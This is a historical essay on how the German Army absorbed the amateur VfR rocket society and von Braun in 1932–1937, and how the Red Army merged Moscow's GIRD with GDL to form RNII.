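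The rocket rose, tilted over and crashed before its parachute opened. Dornberger recalled that it swerved after about 100 feet (30 metres). Siebeneichner, drawing on Neufeld's biography of von Braun, writes that it reached 600 metres and came down about 1,300 metres away, which is probably more accurate. Zak notes that, by all accounts, no other liquid-fuel rocket took off from Kummersdorf.

The Repulsor's motor should have been strong enough. Winter describes a motor that Nebel's engineers designed in 1933 to give 200 kg of thrust on 1.7 kg of propellant a second, which implies an exhaust speed of about 1,150 m/s. If the Repulsor's motor did as well, it would have used about 0.51 kg of propellant a second to produce 60 kg of thrust. Thrust of three times the rocket's weight leaves twice its weight to accelerate it upwards, so it would have gained about 20 m/s of speed every second. After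 11 seconds and about 5.6 kg of propellant, the rocket would have been more than a kilometre up and moving at over 200 m/s, fast enough to coast past 3.5 km. Air resistance would increase the propellant needed, but Nebel's promise was not absurd. The society's main problem was that it could not keep a rocket pointing upwards.

The officers judged the launch a failure and did not pay. Zak thinks this was clearly an excuse for not funding the society. But the verdict was fair on the terms Becker had set, since the rocket reached about a sixth of the promised height and its parachute failed. Zak's suspicion is more convincing when applied to the Army's plans. Within three days of the failed launch, an officer submitted a dimensioned drawing of a concrete test stand, which he had probably been thinking about for some time. Breit believes the failure convinced Becker to bring liquid-fuel work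 entirely under the Ordnance Office. That may be true, but I would not assume that a good flight would have won Nebel much more than his 1,367 marks.

### The Army's terms

After the launch, Becker was still willing to support serious work on liquid-fuel rockets, provided it was done in secret, on an Army site, and under Army control.

Dornberger later gave two reasons for these terms. A weapon could stay secret only inside a military installation with strict security rules, and the Ordnance Office had failed to persuade the inventors to settle down to hard study and give up publicity stunts. In his memoirs he wrote that he and his colleagues wanted to be finished with "theory, unproved claims, and boastful fantasy".

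The Army's terms would have closed the Raketenflugplatz. Secrecy would have ended the paid demonstrations, the articles and the appeals for donations. Moving to Kummersdorf would have meant giving up the workshops that Nebel had equipped by begging and bartering, and the buildings where jobless craftsmen lived rent-free. The Army would have taken command, and Nebel would no longer have been in charge of anything.

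Nebel refused. He had hoped for a large contract, and according to Zak he had also had enough of military control as an officer. Klaus Riedel felt the same way. Riedel was only eleven when the First World War ended, so he had no such memories, but he had helped found the Raketenflugplatz and lived there.

Von Braun, who was 20, argued for a compromise and went to see Becker himself. In a postwar memoir, he recalled that Becker was "by no means such an ogre as had been represented by Nebel" and seemed to be a scientist through and through. Von Braun told him that the society needed publicity to survive, but agreed that the next stage could happen only under the military, because the Berlin site was "utterly inadequate" for the large programme of experiments that spaceflight would need.

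He was right about the site. The rocket at Kummersdorf had weighed four times as much as the police allowed at the site without a special permit. Von Braun had also seen the alternative, the Army's range, which he remembered as covered with cameras and measuring instruments, including some the amateurs had not known existed.

### Why the Army wanted von Braun

Becker then offered von Braun a job. This dismayed Nebel, who feared that the Army was trying to get what the Raketenflugplatz had learned without paying for it. Zak thinks Nebel was probably right. The Army had spent 5,000 marks on the society and offered it another 1,367, together about 3 per cent of one year's rocket budget. By hiring von Braun, the Army gained much of the society's practical knowledge without taking on its debts, quarrels or publicity.

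Dornberger had noticed the young von Braun during the visits to the Raketenflugplatz and at the launch, and was struck by his energy, shrewdness and "astonishing theoretical knowledge". Dornberger also thought that von Braun tried to bring difficulties into the open, which would have been a welcome change from the inventors he had been investigating.

Von Braun's family probably helped too. His father, Magnus von Braun, was a landowner and a founder of a German savings bank, and he became national minister of agriculture in June 1932, the month of the demonstration. Zak writes that these connections made the son a natural go-between for Nebel and the Ordnance Office. Siebeneichner places the family in Germany's conservative circles, where an Army officer would have felt at home. Becker may well have found it easier to trust a minister's son with a secret than Nebel, a salesman who wrote for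 the newspapers, though there is no direct evidence that this decided the matter.

Von Braun also needed the money less than anyone else at the Raketenflugplatz. Many of the others were unemployed and lived partly on welfare. He wanted the chance to build larger rockets while finishing his education.

Von Braun's memoir presents the decision as a joint one. "With considerable reluctance we agreed" that they could not ignore the offer, he wrote, and Nebel and Riedel "rather unwillingly" let him go. He said he hoped to help his friends from inside the Army and to find them work if the Raketenflugplatz closed. Zak calls this a "backdated prophecy", because by the time von Braun wrote it, the Raketenflugplatz had closed and several of his friends had followed him into the Army's programme. As a former weapons engineer living in the United States, he also had good reason to describe his choice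 as a favour to other people. But Siebeneichner partly supports his account, reporting that after the demonstration the Army let von Braun know that he could, in principle, bring anyone with him.

Nebel and von Braun therefore disagreed more about control than about weapons. Both were willing to take the Army's money, and von Braun later compared the Army to a golden cow that the enthusiasts had wanted to milk. But Nebel, unlike von Braun, had an organisation to lose, and he would accept the money only as its head.

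### A contract and a secret doctorate

Von Braun remembered starting work at Kummersdorf on 1 November 1932, and some accounts give 1 October. But according to the papers that Breit cites, the Army made its offer on 20 October, von Braun started on 3 November, and his contract is dated 27 November. Winter describes the arrangement as a research grant that let him work on rockets while he studied physics at the University of Berlin.

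Von Braun was one of several doctoral students whom the Army brought to Kummersdorf from Berlin's universities. Becker wanted to put military research on a scientific footing, and he had an ally in Erich Schumann, who ran the Ordnance Office's research department and was also a professor of physics at the university. Becker held a professorship there too. The two men employed von Braun and also supervised his thesis. Becker was originally going to be one of its examiners, but someone later struck his name from the list.

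This arrangement let von Braun earn a doctorate by building rockets at Kummersdorf, which the VfR could never have offered him, though almost nobody would be allowed to read his dissertation.

The university awarded von Braun the degree on 27 July 1934. The Army immediately classified his thesis on the design, theory and testing of liquid-fuel rockets and filed it under the uninformative title *Über Brennversuche* (On Combustion Experiments). Von Braun kept a draft with 29 photographs, nine more than the official version. One of the photographs missing from the official version shows the test frame after a large explosion. Breit suspects that Becker or Schumann removed some of the material to protect secrets, and that this photograph was removed because it recorded a failure.

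Moritz Pöhlmann, an engineer who later worked on the Army's rockets, said von Braun's thesis had no scientific importance and claimed to have laughed at him about it. Others have doubted that von Braun earned the degree at all, but Breit points out that the university's archive confirms that he did. Pöhlmann may have been partly right about the science, but the Army had wanted a practical basis for building a new weapon, and Breit considers the thesis the foundation of what the Ordnance Office did next.

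### The first team at Kummersdorf

At first von Braun's team was just himself and one mechanic, Heinrich Grünow, who also came from the VfR. Winter quotes a description of Grünow as "a genius mechanic", and Grünow later ran the experimental workshop at Peenemünde. The society had lost its most promising theorist and one of its best craftsmen within a few months of the failed demonstration.

Dornberger counted four men in the original group: himself, von Braun, Grünow and Walter Riedel, an engineer from Heylandt's firm (not Klaus Riedel of the VfR). Zak also has Walter Riedel joining soon after von Braun, but Breit dates his arrival to January 1934, more than a year later. Before that, Riedel had worked on the Army's rocket orders as a Heylandt employee, which may be why Dornberger remembered him as an original member. The Army had treated the company and the society very differently, but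 it hired engineers from both.

The team's main asset was the test stand that Becker had drawn in June. An early application to build it failed, but the Army finished it in December 1932. It had concrete walls, a test room of 6 by 5 metres and a smaller room behind for the observers, who watched the motor through openings fitted with mirrors. The roof slid back and the metal doors folded open for firings, and with both closed the engineers could work in any weather. Dornberger described it as the first fully equipped stand for liquid-fuel rockets in Germany.

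Dornberger recalled that its first test, shortly before Christmas, ended in an explosion that wrecked the stand, which took three months to repair. The team had tried to light a motor designed for about 270 kg of thrust by holding a torch on a long stick near the nozzle. Von Braun instead remembered a successful first firing in January 1933, when a small water-cooled motor gave 140 kg of thrust for a full minute. Breit has shown that von Braun used the same stand from the beginning, so either Dornberger or von Braun must have been wrong about a date or the extent of the damage.

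Unlike Nebel, the Army had the money to rebuild a test stand after an explosion. But its team was still disorganized. When Walter Riedel arrived in 1934, he complained that there were hardly any proper engineering drawings of the rockets and that his new colleagues had been working mostly from hand sketches.

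## How independent rocketry was closed down in Germany, 1933–1937

The VfR and its test site did not long outlast von Braun's move to the Army. The society broke up in a quarrel at the end of 1933, and the Raketenflugplatz closed in the summer of 1934 over an unpaid water bill. The Army was not directly responsible for either, but it played a larger part when the Nazi government then stopped people outside the state from building rockets.

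### The Magdeburg rocket

By the end of 1932 the Raketenflugplatz had almost no income. *Willy Ley* (Buss, 2017), a biography of the society's vice-president, quotes Ley recalling members who stopped paying their dues because "all money belongs to the Führer". According to Winter, Nebel had also trusted a man calling himself Senior Engineer Richter to raise funds. The man, who turned out to have several convictions for marriage fraud, collected donations for three months and kept them all.

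Nebel found new money in Magdeburg, a city west of Berlin. An engineer there, Franz Mengering, believed that people live on the inside of a hollow sphere, with the Sun, Moon and stars in the middle, and that a rocket fired high enough would hit the other side. He persuaded the city's leaders that proving this would bring them fame and tourists. On 27 January 1933, three days before Hitler became chancellor, Nebel signed a contract to launch a man from Magdeburg on 11 June. The price was 25,000 marks, about eighteen times what the Army had offered him for a successful flight the year before. The sponsors included the state railway, the local tram company and two insurance companies.

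Siebeneichner writes that Nebel and his team did not believe in the hollow Earth or in the project's success, but that it paid for their experiments. Herbert Schaefer, an engineer who had joined in 1932, said that he and his colleagues wanted to stay in practice while there was no other work. The chosen pilot, 21-year-old Kurt Heinisch, was living on 7.5 marks of welfare a week. He would have had a parachute but no controls.

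The manned rocket needed a motor with 750 kg of thrust. Hans Hüter, a Swiss-born mechanic, designed one, but the team never had the time or money to fire it. They took a smaller, unmanned rocket to Magdeburg instead. On 9 June an oxygen valve failed. On 11 June, in front of a large crowd, a leaky gasket starved the motor of fuel, and the motor ran for two minutes without lifting the rocket off the stand. Two days later the rocket rose two metres. On 29 June it left a rain-warped wooden rack almost horizontally and landed on its belly about 300 metres away. The sponsors paid 3,200 marks, 13 per cent of the contract price.

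The team built another rocket from the leftover parts, but it was too heavy to fly at the Raketenflugplatz under the police limits of 1931. On 14 July it climbed about 900 metres from an island on the edge of Berlin, but the noise frightened the owner's summer campers. After that the team launched from a motorboat on a lake near Potsdam. River police wearing swastikas came to watch in August, partly because the police owned the boat. Six months after the Nazis took power, the police were still letting amateurs fly rockets. The team's last attempt, on 19 September 1933, failed.

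### The quarrel that ended the society

Ley and the society's president, Hans-Wolf von Dickhuth-Harrach, learned of the Magdeburg contract early in 1933 and drew up a list of charges against Nebel. They accused him of falsifying the accounts, selling articles under false pretences, failing to pay compulsory medical insurance and taking credit for other people's engineering. They also said he had disgraced the society scientifically by supporting the hollow Earth theory. The society suspended him as secretary and removed him from its membership rolls.

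But Nebel kept the Raketenflugplatz. He argued that he had founded it and could run it as he liked, and Winter says he was legally right. Several of the engineers stayed with him because he gave them work and a place to live. The VfR now had no test site, but a factory still billed it for parts of the Magdeburg rocket.

Ley later denied that the VfR had anything to do with the project. Buss found an earlier statement in which Ley told readers that the board had agreed to put on "ONCE a real show" and build a manned liquid-fuel rocket. The board therefore knew about the plan for a manned flight, though it probably did not know that Nebel would promote it as a test of the hollow Earth theory.

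Nebel's secret dealings with the Army made matters worse. He had hidden the 1932 demonstration from the board, and Ley came to feel that Nebel had betrayed the society's aim of building a spaceship. But the quarrel was mainly about money and the society's reputation, and none of the charges Winter lists concerns the Army.

The board took Nebel to court and lost. In a letter to the American society in December 1933, Ley wrote that the case had failed for lack of proof. Many years later he said that the district attorney had seen Nebel's swastika armband and been afraid to act. The earlier, less dramatic explanation is more likely, although Ley had good reason not to mention the armband when writing abroad from Berlin in 1933. In 1972, when both his opponents were dead, Nebel said instead that the society had expelled them, and that Dickhuth-Harrach's grievance was that the engineers would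 not streamline his Opel.

After a stormy meeting at the end of 1933, Ley and Dickhuth-Harrach gave up on the VfR. On 4 January 1934 they wrote to all its members, urging them to move to an older body, the Society for Progress in Traffic Technics (EVFV, from its German name). They promised serious work on rockets "without sensationalism" and closed with "Heil Hitler!" That month Cleator came to Berlin and signed an agreement for mutual support between the British society and the VfR, which had practically ceased to exist. Siebeneichner notes that the VfR survived on paper until 1941.

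### The water bill

Nebel held on to the Raketenflugplatz for a few more months. In the summer of 1934 a city official handed him a 1,600-mark bill for water that had leaked from the taps since September 1930. He could not pay it, and the city cancelled the lease.

The Gestapo probably raided the site, because Ley remembered a uniformed man turning him away and saying that the secret police were inside seizing documents and equipment. Buss connects the raid with Nebel's letters to England. Siebeneichner treats the claim, common in popular histories, that the raid ended the work there as a myth, and suggests that the enthusiasts preferred a heroic ending to one caused by their own quarrels. Schaefer's notebook supports him, since it records no motor tests after September 1933, although Schaefer kept visiting the site almost daily until late 1934.

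The VfR would probably have broken up even without the Army's involvement. Poverty alone might not have been enough, since the society had lost more than half its members by early 1932 and still flew rockets that year. But its leaders were suing the man who controlled its only test site, and he had just failed publicly in front of his sponsors. The Raketenflugplatz would have closed too, because nobody there could pay the city's bill for 1,600 marks. The Army had weakened the group by hiring von Braun and the mechanic Grünow, and it could easily have paid the bill, but there is no sign that it asked the city to issue it.

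The Nazi takeover of German associations does not explain the end of the VfR either, since the government did not order it to close and allowed its members to regroup in the EVFV. But the state was responsible for the fact that nobody opened another test site in the next few years. Debts and quarrels don't explain that, because German industry was recovering and young men like Albert Püllenberg were keen to build rockets.

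### What the government banned

The police limits of 1931 had been about safety. The Nazi government's measures were about secrecy, and they became much stricter in 1934. Buss and Winter describe these:

| Date | Who acted | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| April 1933 | German authorities | Arrested the VfR engineer Rolf Engel and a colleague for writing to foreign engineers, and confiscated their group's papers |
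| 6 April 1934 | Propaganda Ministry | Banned discussion of the military uses of rockets and publication of technical details |
| Summer 1934 | Gestapo | Arrested Nebel in the purge of the SA, the Nazi Party's paramilitary force |
| August 1934 | Gestapo | Raided the home of the writer Werner Brügel, who was about to give a radio talk on rockets |
| Before 1937 | Gestapo | Called in Püllenberg and warned him to stop his experiments |

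The April 1934 decree is the clearest formal ban, though people remembered its terms differently. Ley claimed that it forbade editors to print the word "rocket". W. L. Schlesinger, who had edited a Jewish newspaper in Germany, recalled a circular requiring editors to submit any story about rocket research to the censor first. Krafft Ehricke, a spaceflight enthusiast who later worked at Peenemünde, thought the ban covered only military rockets. Ley was exaggerating, since the EVFV's magazine published articles on spaceflight until May 1937. In August of that year Hans Kaiser, an astronomer in Breslau, founded a new spaceflight society, which had about 400 members by the start of the war and published a journal until a paper shortage in 1943.

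The police sometimes went beyond the decree. Brügel's planned talk, for example, was about exploring the stratosphere, which was neither a military subject nor obviously a technical one.

It is less clear whether any law banned experiments. Winter writes that the government strictly forbade private rocket building, but he names no decree, date or issuing body. Püllenberg's case looks more like pressure than a consistently enforced law. After the warning he kept experimenting in Hanover and Bremen until 1937, sometimes very loudly, and nobody seems to have arrested him.

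Other people fared worse, because prosecutors could charge them with negligent treason, which meant giving away secrets through carelessness. They charged Engel and also Friedrich Sander, a manufacturer who had sold a large order of life-saving rockets to the Italian government. Sander went to prison for four years. Inventors could not easily know what the Army regarded as secret, so the charge probably deterred them more than a published list of rules would have.

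The EVFV did no experiments, perhaps because it would not accept the government's terms for funding. One of its members, a Dr Steinitz, told Cleator in London in October 1934 that the government had promised the society a lot of money for research, provided the results stayed secret and belonged to the state. The society refused, believing the government wanted a weapon. The story is second-hand, but the terms closely resemble those Becker had offered Nebel two years earlier.

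The extent of the Army's role in this is uncertain. Buss takes the seizure of Engel's papers as a sign that some officers already wanted to end private experiments. That is possible, but in the spring of 1933 the police were arresting people for many kinds of foreign contact, and Nebel was still free to fly rockets. The evidence for an Army campaign is stronger from 1934, especially in Nebel's case.

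### Nebel's arrest and his patent

Nebel seemed well placed under the new government. He had served in the same fighter squadron as Hermann Göring, now one of the most powerful men in Germany, and he had friends in the SA and in the Stahlhelm, a nationalist veterans' league. In 1934 he sent his pamphlet on "rocket torpedoes" to the SA, just before Hitler had its leaders murdered at the end of June. The Army regarded the SA as a rival and wanted to keep the military uses of rockets secret. It denounced Nebel to the Gestapo, according to Buss, and the police arrested him during the purge.

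The police released Nebel after a few days. Nebel said he owed his release to a police commissioner who had been a regular spectator at the Raketenflugplatz. Siebeneichner thinks the reasons for the arrest are still unclear, and mentions both Nebel's craving for attention and his links with the SA. The Army's complaint would explain why the police had his name, and the purge would explain why they arrested him that week. Nebel had been promoting rocket weapons to the wrong people, and was not arrested for opposing them.

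The Army never let Nebel into its programme. By his own account, the Gestapo made him sign a promise in May 1936 to stay out of rocket research for life. But he and Klaus Riedel had applied in 1931 for a patent on their liquid-fuel motor, and the German patent office granted it in 1936. The patent was a problem for the Army, which was building its own large liquid-fuel motors. Nebel wrote that Becker and Dornberger settled the matter in July 1937 by buying the rights for 75,000 marks, of which he took 50,000 and Riedel 25,000. Nebel is unreliable about his own importance, so the figures need some caution. If they are right, the Army paid about fifty-five times as much for the patent rights as it had offered for a successful flight in 1932.

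### Where the members went

Most of the working engineers from the Raketenflugplatz did not go straight to the Army. Klaus Riedel, Heinisch, Hüter, Schaefer and Helmut Zoike took jobs at the electrical company Siemens, where Captain Altvater, a friend and mentor of Riedel's, was in charge of developing an aircraft autopilot. This was a sensible choice after Kummersdorf and Magdeburg. Zoike later explained that the group thought they could build rockets but knew they could not steer them, so they saw the work on gyroscopes and controls as a continuation of rocketry.

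Schaefer described the time at Siemens as being "placed in cold storage" until Peenemünde was ready for them. He was looking back long afterwards, when he knew where his friends had ended up, so the phrase is weak evidence that the Army had arranged it. Riedel, Heinisch and Hüter joined the Army's programme from 1937, and Zoike followed in September 1938 after eight weeks as a soldier. Schaefer left for the United States in 1936 and eventually worked for NASA.

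Von Braun had chosen the Army while the Raketenflugplatz was still open. Riedel, like Nebel, turned down the Army's terms in 1932, but he accepted them five years later. Nobody forced him to, but by then no private employer in Germany could have hired him to build a large rocket.

Püllenberg went to work for the Army willingly enough in 1939, once he had the degree that Dornberger had asked for. Several of his assistants joined too, including Konrad Dannenberg, who later worked on the American manned space programme. Dornberger does not mention in his account of his first meeting with Püllenberg that the experiments were forbidden. The Gestapo had already called Püllenberg in when the Army offered him a job, and the offer must have looked different to him as a result.

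Arthur Rudolph had come to the Army through Pietsch's motor, not through the VfR. Engel eventually entered state service despite his arrest, and ran a rocket research station for the SS during the war. Before his arrest he had assisted Johannes Winkler, the VfR's first president, at a small, short-lived rocket institute in Dessau. Winkler went back to the aircraft maker Junkers. In 1936 the government's aviation research institute also recruited a rocket engineer, Eugen Sänger, an Austrian who had been working with two colleagues in Vienna. From 1937 it built him a laboratory at Trauen in northern Germany.

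Ley was never likely to follow them. In 1932 he had spent months in Berlin libraries collecting evidence that rockets would always be worse weapons than guns or bombers. He also made his living by writing about rockets for the public, and the decree of April 1934 left him much less to write about. By late 1934 he suspected that someone was reading his mail. Cleator noticed that letters from Germany arrived slit open and gummed shut again, and his German correspondents asked him to write on plain paper and avoid the word "rocket". Ley left in 1935, first for Britain and then for the United States.

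### How few of the Army's engineers came from the societies

Buss says that the Army recruited very few rocket enthusiasts before 1937, and the individual careers support him. Von Braun and Grünow joined in 1932, and Winter records no other VfR member joining until the move to Peenemünde. Siebeneichner, however, writes that more and more people from the Raketenflugplatz went over to the military after 1932.

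Nobody seems to have published a count of the staff who came from the rocket societies. Winter names twelve in total from the VfR, Püllenberg's group and Kaiser's society, several of whom joined only during the war. The list is certainly incomplete, but according to Neufeld the programme employed hundreds of people in the later 1930s and then thousands. Twelve people would be 4 per cent of a staff of 300 and less than 1 per cent of 2,000. Even if Winter missed half of them, the societies supplied a very small share of the staff.

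The Army created most of that organisation itself, with help from the new air force. In 1935 the two services agreed to develop rockets for aircraft as well as missiles, and their joint programme funded Peenemünde, which opened on the Baltic coast in May 1937. Dornberger preferred to keep development in the Army's own workshops and use private companies only for secondary work, so he needed far more draughtsmen, machinists and specialists than any rocket society could have supplied. He hired few enthusiasts, but they could hold very senior posts, as von Braun did when he was the new centre's technical head at 25.

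## How GIRD was merged with a Red Army laboratory, 1931–1934

The German Army hired rocket engineers one at a time and let their society fall apart. The Red Army took over the Moscow GIRD as a group, including its leader, Korolev, and its unfinished projects, and merged it with the Gas Dynamics Laboratory (GDL) in a new institute. The merger took almost twenty months to arrange. GIRD's leaders supported it, but Korolev lost his senior position within four months of the merger.

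### From evening work to Army money

GIRD grew out of an advertisement that Tsander placed in a Moscow evening paper in December 1930, asking readers interested in "interplanetary communications" to write to him. About 150 people did. *Challenge to Apollo* (Siddiqi, 2000) describes how the group that formed around him built rockets after work and often sold family valuables to pay for them. Osoaviakhim's reward of 1,000 roubles for Tsander's motor was too little to support a workshop.

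When Korolev took charge of GIRD in May 1932, he sought more money to pay its members and buy better equipment. By August the Red Army's office for military inventions was funding part of the work, although GIRD still belonged to Osoaviakhim. Tikhonravov recalled that the money was never enough, and that most of it came through the efforts of GIRD's leaders, which "met with complete understanding" from Tukhachevsky, the Red Army's chief of armaments.

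According to Winter, the office for military inventions did not fund the sister group in Leningrad, which had over 400 members by 1932 and worked from an attic. Its president, Vladimir Razumov, got 15,000 roubles by going to Moscow to see Tukhachevsky in person. That was fifteen times the reward in Tsander's contract.

GIRD had more to offer the Army in aircraft than in spaceships. Korolev hoped his rocket plane would fly higher than ordinary aeroplanes could, and air forces had good reason to want that. *A Soviet Quasi-Market for Inventions* (Harrison, 2004), a study based on Red Army and defence industry archives, explains that propellers and piston engines were reaching their limits in speed and altitude between the wars, and that nobody knew what would replace them. Rockets, which need no air, were one candidate.

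For the rocket plane, Korolev chose a tailless wooden glider designed by Boris Cheranovsky. It had a 12-metre wingspan and weighed 200 kg without the motor. It made nine flights as a glider, some with Tsander's motor on board. GIRD was also designing a small winged missile, an early form of cruise missile. By the time of the merger, the group had delivered neither a working rocket plane nor a missile.

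### Tukhachevsky's plan

Tukhachevsky began planning the merger before his office paid GIRD anything. Tsander's diary records that on 1 February 1932 Tukhachevsky held a conference with commanders from the air force, artillery and chemical troops, representatives of Osoaviakhim, and members of the Moscow and Leningrad groups to discuss the reasons for combining GIRD with GDL. According to a Soviet biography of Korolev that Winter quotes, Tukhachevsky felt it would be improper to "rob Osoaviakhim" of a group it had just set up, so he planned to build a new research centre around GIRD. He negotiated directly with Korolev, and Tsander also agreed to the idea.

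On 8 April the heads of the Leningrad group wrote to Tukhachevsky to repeat their support. In May Tukhachevsky sent a memorandum to the chairman of the Council of Labour and Defence, the government body that coordinated the economy with military needs, saying that rockets offered unlimited possibilities for firing shells of any power to any distance and could take aircraft into the stratosphere. Korolev was offering something close to the stratospheric aircraft. On 4 July the government's defence commission approved more research on rockets and new aircraft engines, and the Army's money reached GIRD the following month.

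Soviet engineers had for some time been citing German progress to ask officials for money, much as German officers used reports of foreign rockets. In May 1931 GDL's director, Boris Petropavlovsky, sent the Red Army a survey of rocketry abroad. He described German firms and research groups competing for patents and funds within a voluntary society for space travel that included representatives of the armed services. That month Glushko, GDL's specialist in liquid-fuel engines, reported that military circles in the West were "keenly interested" in rocket weapons. Both men were partly right, since the German Army already had a rocket budget.

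In 1932 Rolf Engel, a VfR engineer whom Harrison describes as a communist or a sympathiser, sent a report on German rocketry that reached Tukhachevsky. He also offered to bring a group of specialists to the Soviet Union. The German authorities arrested Engel in April 1933 over his letters to foreign engineers, possibly without knowing about this offer.

The two Soviet laboratories had meanwhile begun to cooperate. Tikhonravov's team at GIRD designed a rocket, the 05, around one of Glushko's engines from GDL. But bureaucracy stalled the merger, and GIRD's poor management added to the delay. Red Army auditors were satisfied with the staff but found gaps in the accounts, which Korolev had to explain. Tsander's death in March 1933 and the slow progress lowered morale further.

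GIRD finally had a success on 17 August 1933, when its GIRD-09 rocket flew for 13 seconds after failures on 11 and 13 August. Korolev wrote in the group's news-sheet that "Soviet rockets must conquer space!" The decree creating the new institute came five weeks later. The flight may have sped up the decree, though Tukhachevsky had already wanted the merger for a year and a half.

### Two decrees in six weeks

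The Army created the institute, and the government almost immediately gave it to someone else. The main steps were these:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 21 September 1933 | The Revolutionary Military Council, the Red Army's governing body, orders the creation of the Reactive Scientific Research Institute (RNII); Tukhachevsky signs the decree |
| 1 October 1933 | GDL becomes the institute's Leningrad branch |
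| October 1933 | The Army's office for military inventions takes GIRD over from Osoaviakhim |
| 31 October 1933 | The Council of Labour and Defence places RNII under the People's Commissariat of Heavy Industry |
| January 1934 | GDL's staff move to Moscow |

The Army therefore owned RNII for 40 days. Winter dates the transfer to the commissariat of heavy industry, in effect a ministry, to 15 November, which may be when the commissariat actually took possession.

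Siddiqi and Harrison explain the transfer differently. In Siddiqi's account, military leaders senior to Tukhachevsky saw little future in rockets and refused to let him have the institute. Harrison thinks that Tukhachevsky was trying to monopolise the field by both paying for rocket research and owning the laboratory that did it, and that the government stopped him. The central institutes for aircraft and aircraft engines had also recently gone to heavy industry. Both explanations could be true, but this precedent makes Harrison's more convincing, because the government could have treated the rocket institute like the others without having a low opinion of rockets.

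The new institute moved into a former diesel engine factory on the edge of Moscow, where the engineers converted some of the old engine beds to hold rocket motors. The factory was a great improvement on the wine cellar where GIRD had worked. Korolev, who was 26, came to the opening party in a military tunic with the badges of a divisional engineer, a rank roughly equivalent to major general.

His colleagues gained less. On 16 November the head of the office for military inventions asked Tukhachevsky for 2,500 roubles to share among the GIRD members, to mark the new institute and their first rocket flight. With a staff of about 100, that would have come to 25 roubles each.

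### Why a civilian ministry's institute worked for the Army

Harrison distinguishes between the organisation that owned a Soviet laboratory and the one that paid for its research. Heavy industry owned RNII, so it controlled the institute's buildings and appointments. The Red Army drew up a yearly plan of the inventions it wanted and contracted most of them out to institutes belonging to industry. The Army bought much of RNII's work, so RNII could not easily ignore it.

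Harrison gives a detailed breakdown of the institute's funding only for 1940, after several reorganisations. That year the institute planned to spend 11.7 million roubles. About 49 per cent was to come from the state budget, 29 per cent from contracts, mainly with the Red Army, and 21 per cent from the ministry that owned it. Army contracts therefore made up well under half of the planned funding, but the state budget could also pay for weapons the government had ordered by decree.

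The heavy industry commissariat also had a military role. It ran the arms factories until December 1936, when the government split off a separate commissariat for the defence industry. Sergo Ordzhonikidze, who headed heavy industry, was responsible for supplying the Red Army with weapons, so he had no obvious reason to protect spaceflight research from military demands.

RNII was small by the standards of Soviet defence. It had 403 staff in 1935, up from roughly 300 at GIRD and GDL combined in 1933. Its planned output for 1937 was worth 4.5 million roubles, less than 0.1 per cent of what the army and navy spent on equipment that year.

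### Kleimenov and Korolev

Tukhachevsky appointed Ivan Kleimenov, the military engineer who had headed GDL, as director of RNII, and made Korolev his deputy. The division of power between the two groups was less fair than it looked, because GDL had about twice as many staff as GIRD and had been working for the Army for years.

The two men disagreed about what the institute was for. Kleimenov thought its most urgent task was to develop solid-propellant artillery rockets. Siddiqi writes that Kleimenov was not a rocket specialist and was known for his poor understanding of the field. Even so, he had to satisfy the Army, so it was reasonable to favor GDL's working powder rockets over Korolev's rocket plane, which did not yet work.

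The breaking point may have been a quarrel over the institute's production shop. According to RussianSpaceWeb's *History of the Rocket Research Institute, RNII*, Korolev sent Kleimenov a report on 17 January 1934 that harshly criticised the shop and demanded the dismissal of its entire management. The criticism was apparently unfounded. Kleimenov responded by asking the Communist Party's Central Committee to dismiss Korolev. Korolev instead became head of the section for winged missiles, and Georgi Langemak, a solid-propellant specialist from GDL, replaced him as deputy.

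GIRD engineers still had a voice at RNII after Korolev's demotion. Korolev, Tikhonravov and Pobedonostsev sat on its technical council of leading engineers, along with Glushko and Vyacheslav Dudakov from GDL. Langemak chaired the council. But Siddiqi writes that some former GDL staff still regarded the GIRD people as "crackpots". The institute also dropped several liquid-fuel projects, including the rocket-powered aircraft, at least for a time.

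Kleimenov was willing to use the prestige of spaceflight when it suited him. Around the time of these disputes, he wrote to Tsiolkovsky, then in his late seventies, inviting him to join RNII as one of its "leading workers". Tsiolkovsky accepted an honorary place and stayed in Kaluga.

The quarrel got worse in the spring. On 27 May 1934 Leonid Korneev, an engineer from GIRD, complained to the local Communist Party committee that Kleimenov was suppressing work on liquid-fuel rockets. Two days later Korolev, the spaceflight enthusiast, made a similar complaint to Tukhachevsky, the Red Army's chief of armaments, seeking protection from Kleimenov, a director working for industry. Harrison describes a "huge row" with Korolev and Tukhachevsky on one side and Kleimenov and Ordzhonikidze on the other.

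When Kleimenov fired Korneev, he gave Tukhachevsky another chance to control a rocket laboratory. In 1935 Tukhachevsky set up Design Bureau No. 7 inside the Army to work on liquid-oxygen missiles, with Korneev in charge and other engineers from RNII on the staff. It was always much smaller than RNII, with 13 scientific workers in 1938 compared with RNII's 44.

### Liquid oxygen or nitric acid

The engineers who wanted liquid fuel also disagreed about which oxidiser to burn it with. Siddiqi (2014), in *Fighting Each Other*, writes that this dispute "almost tore the institute apart" and that many engineers left when their favoured propellant was not chosen.

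Glushko preferred nitric acid, which let soldiers keep a fuelled rocket ready to fire. Decades later, crews still needed up to 20 hours to prepare an early Soviet intercontinental missile that used liquid oxygen. Nitric acid was also cheap, needed no complicated ignition system, and had been easy for him to get in Leningrad.

Liquid oxygen generally gives a faster exhaust than nitric acid, which by the rocket equation matters far more for spaceflight than for artillery. Suppose that a good oxygen motor has an exhaust speed of 3,000 m/s and that changing to nitric acid lowers it by a tenth, to 2,700 m/s. A missile that has to reach 1,100 m/s, enough to match the range of the Paris Gun, would then need to weigh about 1.50 times as much full as empty, instead of 1.44 times. A single-stage rocket going into orbit would need to weigh about 18 times as much full as empty, instead of 13. An artillery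 officer could accept the slower exhaust to get a rocket that was ready to fire, but a spaceship designer would have good reason to put up with the frozen valves.

Acid and oxygen each had supporters among both the soldiers and the space enthusiasts, though. Glushko, who designed acid engines, had wanted to go into space since he was a boy and had written to Tsiolkovsky at 15. Tikhonravov kept working with oxygen at RNII, but he had designed a GIRD rocket around one of Glushko's acid engines. Korolev later chose another of them for his rocket glider. Tukhachevsky, the military patron, set up a separate bureau for oxygen rockets when RNII neglected them. Engineers often backed the propellant they already knew how to handle, and there was too little money to test both thoroughly.

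### Harrison's market for inventions

Harrison offers a more general explanation for the mergers and quarrels. He argues that Soviet military research worked as a "quasi-market", in which the state let its own organisations bargain and compete but kept the power to set the rules and overrule the results. Inventors proposed projects, the Army and industry paid for some of them, and Stalin or his committees could step in at any time.

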